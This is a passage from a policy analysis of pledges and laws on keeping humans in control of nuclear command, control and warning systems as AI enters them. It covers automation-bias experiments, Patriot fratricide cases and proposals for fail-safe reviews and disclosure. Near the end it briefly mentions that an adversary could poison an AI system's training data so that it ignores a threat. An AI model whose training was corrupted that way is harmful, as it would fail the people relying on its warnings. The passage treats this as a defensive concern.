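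The Trump administration kept the pledge but reworded it. In its national report for the 2026 review conference, it promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", dropping the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The new version could be broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or narrower, because one person somewhere in the process of informing the president would satisfy it. The change may also have been made only for brevity. France's report to the same conference referred to the 2022 commitment, which Britain, France and the United States had repeated in October 2025.

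### The Biden–Xi statement

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Washington had worked on this for a couple of years. He called the statement much simpler and less expansive than the American pledge. He described it as the same sentence in each government's account of the meeting and would not call it an agreement.

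That sentence omits the word "informing". McGuire's recollections suggest why American officials could accept the omission, although he was discussing an earlier text. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, recommended that only humans authorise nuclear use. McGuire said people sometimes garble this as "no AI in NC3", which he considers profoundly wrong. He thinks AI has to be present throughout NC3 and will greatly improve early warning and detection, but that the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

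The wording agreed in 2024 makes the same distinction as his remark, although the remark does not prove what the negotiators intended. The statement rules out a machine that decides to use nuclear weapons, but a Chinese system that alerted a command centre without anyone's approval would be consistent with it. The statement therefore can't help to determine who or what sends the alert that the Pentagon timed at three to four minutes.

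China's November 2025 white paper on arms control is broader but no more specific. It calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for weapons systems to remain under human control. An automatic alert could satisfy the responsibility requirement, because the commander who switched it on would still be responsible for it.

### American law

The US Congress included such a pledge in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638, quoted by the Arms Control Association, makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy applies after the president has decided, so it does not cover missile warning.

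The law is more exact than any of the international texts about the step it does cover. A "positive" action is one that a person has to take, which rules out letting a machine proceed unless someone objects. The law is still a statement of policy that says "should". A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress had not passed that bill when it adopted the softer wording in December 2024.

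### The United Nations resolution

Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its first operative paragraph demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. The second urges nuclear powers to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control where AI is involved, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell other states voluntarily how they carry this out, "without prejudice to national security". None of the other texts comes as close to requesting a description of procedures.

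No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the nine opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those who abstained. Mennesson and Harjani infer that the nuclear powers did not want the resolution to create expectations about their conduct, even though it is not legally binding.

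The governments gave other reasons. The French delegate, speaking for all three Western powers in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated the 2022 pledge. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text did not address risks outside NC3 or differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and how much they disclose.

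According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. India abstained on the draft resolution because, it said, states did not yet share an understanding of the concepts and AI might improve NC3. Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text did not address what is specific about human control in the nuclear field. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over nuclear powers that "still elected to turn their back".

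A vote against the resolution does not show that a state has automated its warning system. The opponents range from the United States, whose satellites watch most of the world, to North Korea, which has no known warning satellites. The American vote also followed a wider change in policy. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US delegation objected that the companion resolution might lead to a global regime with centralised control over the technology. The Western explanation is slightly more informative, because governments that cite the benefits of AI in nuclear command probably want to use it there, but it doesn't show at which step they would use it.

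The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. At a committee meeting that October, India again said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) reports that Mexico's foreign minister was still promoting the initiative in November. In early December, members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

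### The 2026 treaty review and Russia's position

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 came close to a text that nuclear powers might have accepted by consensus. Elbahtimy reports in *One Day To Go* that the second revised draft of the final document called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. The third draft dropped this call and mentioned only discussions of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the AI language in the earlier drafts.

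The language was dropped, but the conference still became the third in a row to end without a consensus outcome, as recorded in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. The failure is therefore not evidence that the nuclear powers reject human control, although the deletion shows that at least one of them would not accept that wording.

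Russia had made its own promise in its national report to the same conference. It stated that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the top political and military leadership, according to an unofficial machine translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. This goes further than anything Schwartz and Horowitz attributed to Russia in their 2025 list of states with such commitments.

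Russia seems to object to the draft more over shared definitions than over the principle. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The problem with definitions is real. Su and colleagues find that states have yet to specify which actions must remain under human oversight. But a state that rejects every proposed term also stays free to interpret its own. "Decisive role" would fit both a leader who personally orders each launch and one who switches Perimeter to an automatic mode, if such a mode exists.

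### Which steps the pledges cover

Critics often claim that these pledges cover only the decision to launch and leave detection, classification and release open to automation. The table compares this claim with the ordinary meaning of each pledge's text.

| Text | Detection, tracking and classification | Release of a warning | Attack assessment | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the decision |
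|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Only if "critical to informing" | Only if "critical to informing" | Very probably | Yes | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| US law, fiscal 2025 | No | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
| UN resolution, 2025 | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms | Yes | In general terms |
| US national report, 2026 | Possibly, as part of "informing" | Possibly | Probably | Yes | Yes |
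| Russian national report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Indian statement to the UN, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The claim fits the Biden–Xi and Indian statements exactly. It is too strong for the Western pledge and the UN resolution, which can reasonably be read as covering parts of the warning chain. Even those two don't mention detection, classification or release, or specify what a person must do at those steps. A government could therefore automate any of them and plausibly say it had kept its word.

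The pledges also differ in which technology they cover. The American law applies only to AI, as does the resolution's request for published policies. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" to mean systems trained on data, which excludes programs that follow hand-written rules. By that definition, neither the NORAD message computer of 1980 nor the Soviet computer that alarmed Petrov contained any AI. The 2022 pledge and the resolution's main demand would also cover ordinary software.

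### Whether a person who is present decides

A government can keep its pledge even if the person in the loop approves whatever the computer shows. Psychologists have measured how often people do this in other fields, starting with aviation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave wrong advice. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded to the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

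Professionals did not do much better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, and the pilots missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to report. All the pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, though no other instrument showed a fire. More experienced pilots were no less prone to these errors, but pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

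Militaries habitually assign two people to dangerous tasks. A later experiment by the same group, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow a computer's wrong advice or miss events that it had missed. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events that the computer had missed. In missile warning, such training would make crews less likely to accept a false alarm, but no less likely to miss an attack that the computer had missed.

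The largest study in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). It tested 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

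These results support the case for educating operators, although a short course might move them from distrust to excessive trust. But the participants were ordinary adults who faced no consequences for a mistake, and Horowitz and Kahn measured their background in AI, not their experience with the task. The results can't be used to predict how often a trained warning officer would accept a false alarm.

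### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The closest real cases come from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. In each case the system had misclassified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

The Tornado's approach resembled a radar-homing missile's. According to the British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's classification criteria were too broad and the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms.

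The F/A-18 case shows how a person can lose control without knowing it. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready in preparation for a possible engagement. The system was in automatic firing mode, so readying them allowed it to fire. The officer thought the system was at level 5, waiting for approval, but it was at level 6 or higher.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Patriots mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only one for every 20,500 sorties but 18 percent of the 11 targets they engaged. Because real attacks were so rare,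 even two errors made up a large share of the engagements, and operators had to catch such errors.

More human control would not have fully solved the problem. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The crew might not have fired if they had trusted the system more.

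Long practice in dismissing false alarms has given nuclear warning officers one advantage over Patriot crews. Better software could reduce that practice by removing most false tracks before anyone sees them. Officers would then see the computer make fewer mistakes, and the experiments with pilots and students suggest that they would check it less. Crews could compensate by training with deliberate false alarms, a kind of training the Tornado inquiry found missing.

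### Proposals for more disclosure

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants governments to do more than keep a human in the loop. It argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to question them. The organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposes that every nuclear state include AI in fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that testers can adequately check them, but these assumptions may not hold for AI.

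Such a review could find a fault before it caused a false alarm. In 1980, it took a chip failure for investigators to discover that nobody at NORAD could see its outgoing messages. But reviewers would need access to classified systems, and most of their findings would probably stay secret, so outsiders would learn that a government had checked its warning system but perhaps little about how it works.

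Rivals could also inform each other directly. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. There is a precedent for closer contact, as American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado Springs over the New Year of 2000 to share warning data in case the date change caused computer errors. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Both arrangements concerned launch data, whereas an exchange of procedures would cover matters such as who must approve a warning and whether a second sensor has to confirm it.

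States have a strong security reason to withhold details such as thresholds and delays, which an attacker could exploit. Mennesson and Harjani warn that an enemy could also corrupt the data used to train an AI system so that the system ignores a particular threat. This would be easier if the enemy knew which software performs which step. Pakistan's complaint about differing disclosure practices also has some merit, because a state with few weapons may depend more on keeping an enemy uncertain.

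These arguments are weaker against publishing a rule about human approval. A government could state that an officer must approve every strategic warning before it leaves a sensor site, without revealing a threshold, a range or a time. The United States has already released the equivalent rule for regional warnings, but blacked out the performance measures in the same instruction. Publishing the rule would still help an enemy somewhat, by revealing that disabling or deceiving one crew could delay a warning.

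Rivals could not easily verify such a statement, and commanders might suspend the rule in a crisis. It would still be more informative than the existing pledges, because it would be false if software sent the warnings, and the officers and contractors who worked on the system would know it was false. A complete statement would also specify when commanders may drop the requirement, as they can drop the second button press for regional warnings. A government would have more reason to keep that part secret.
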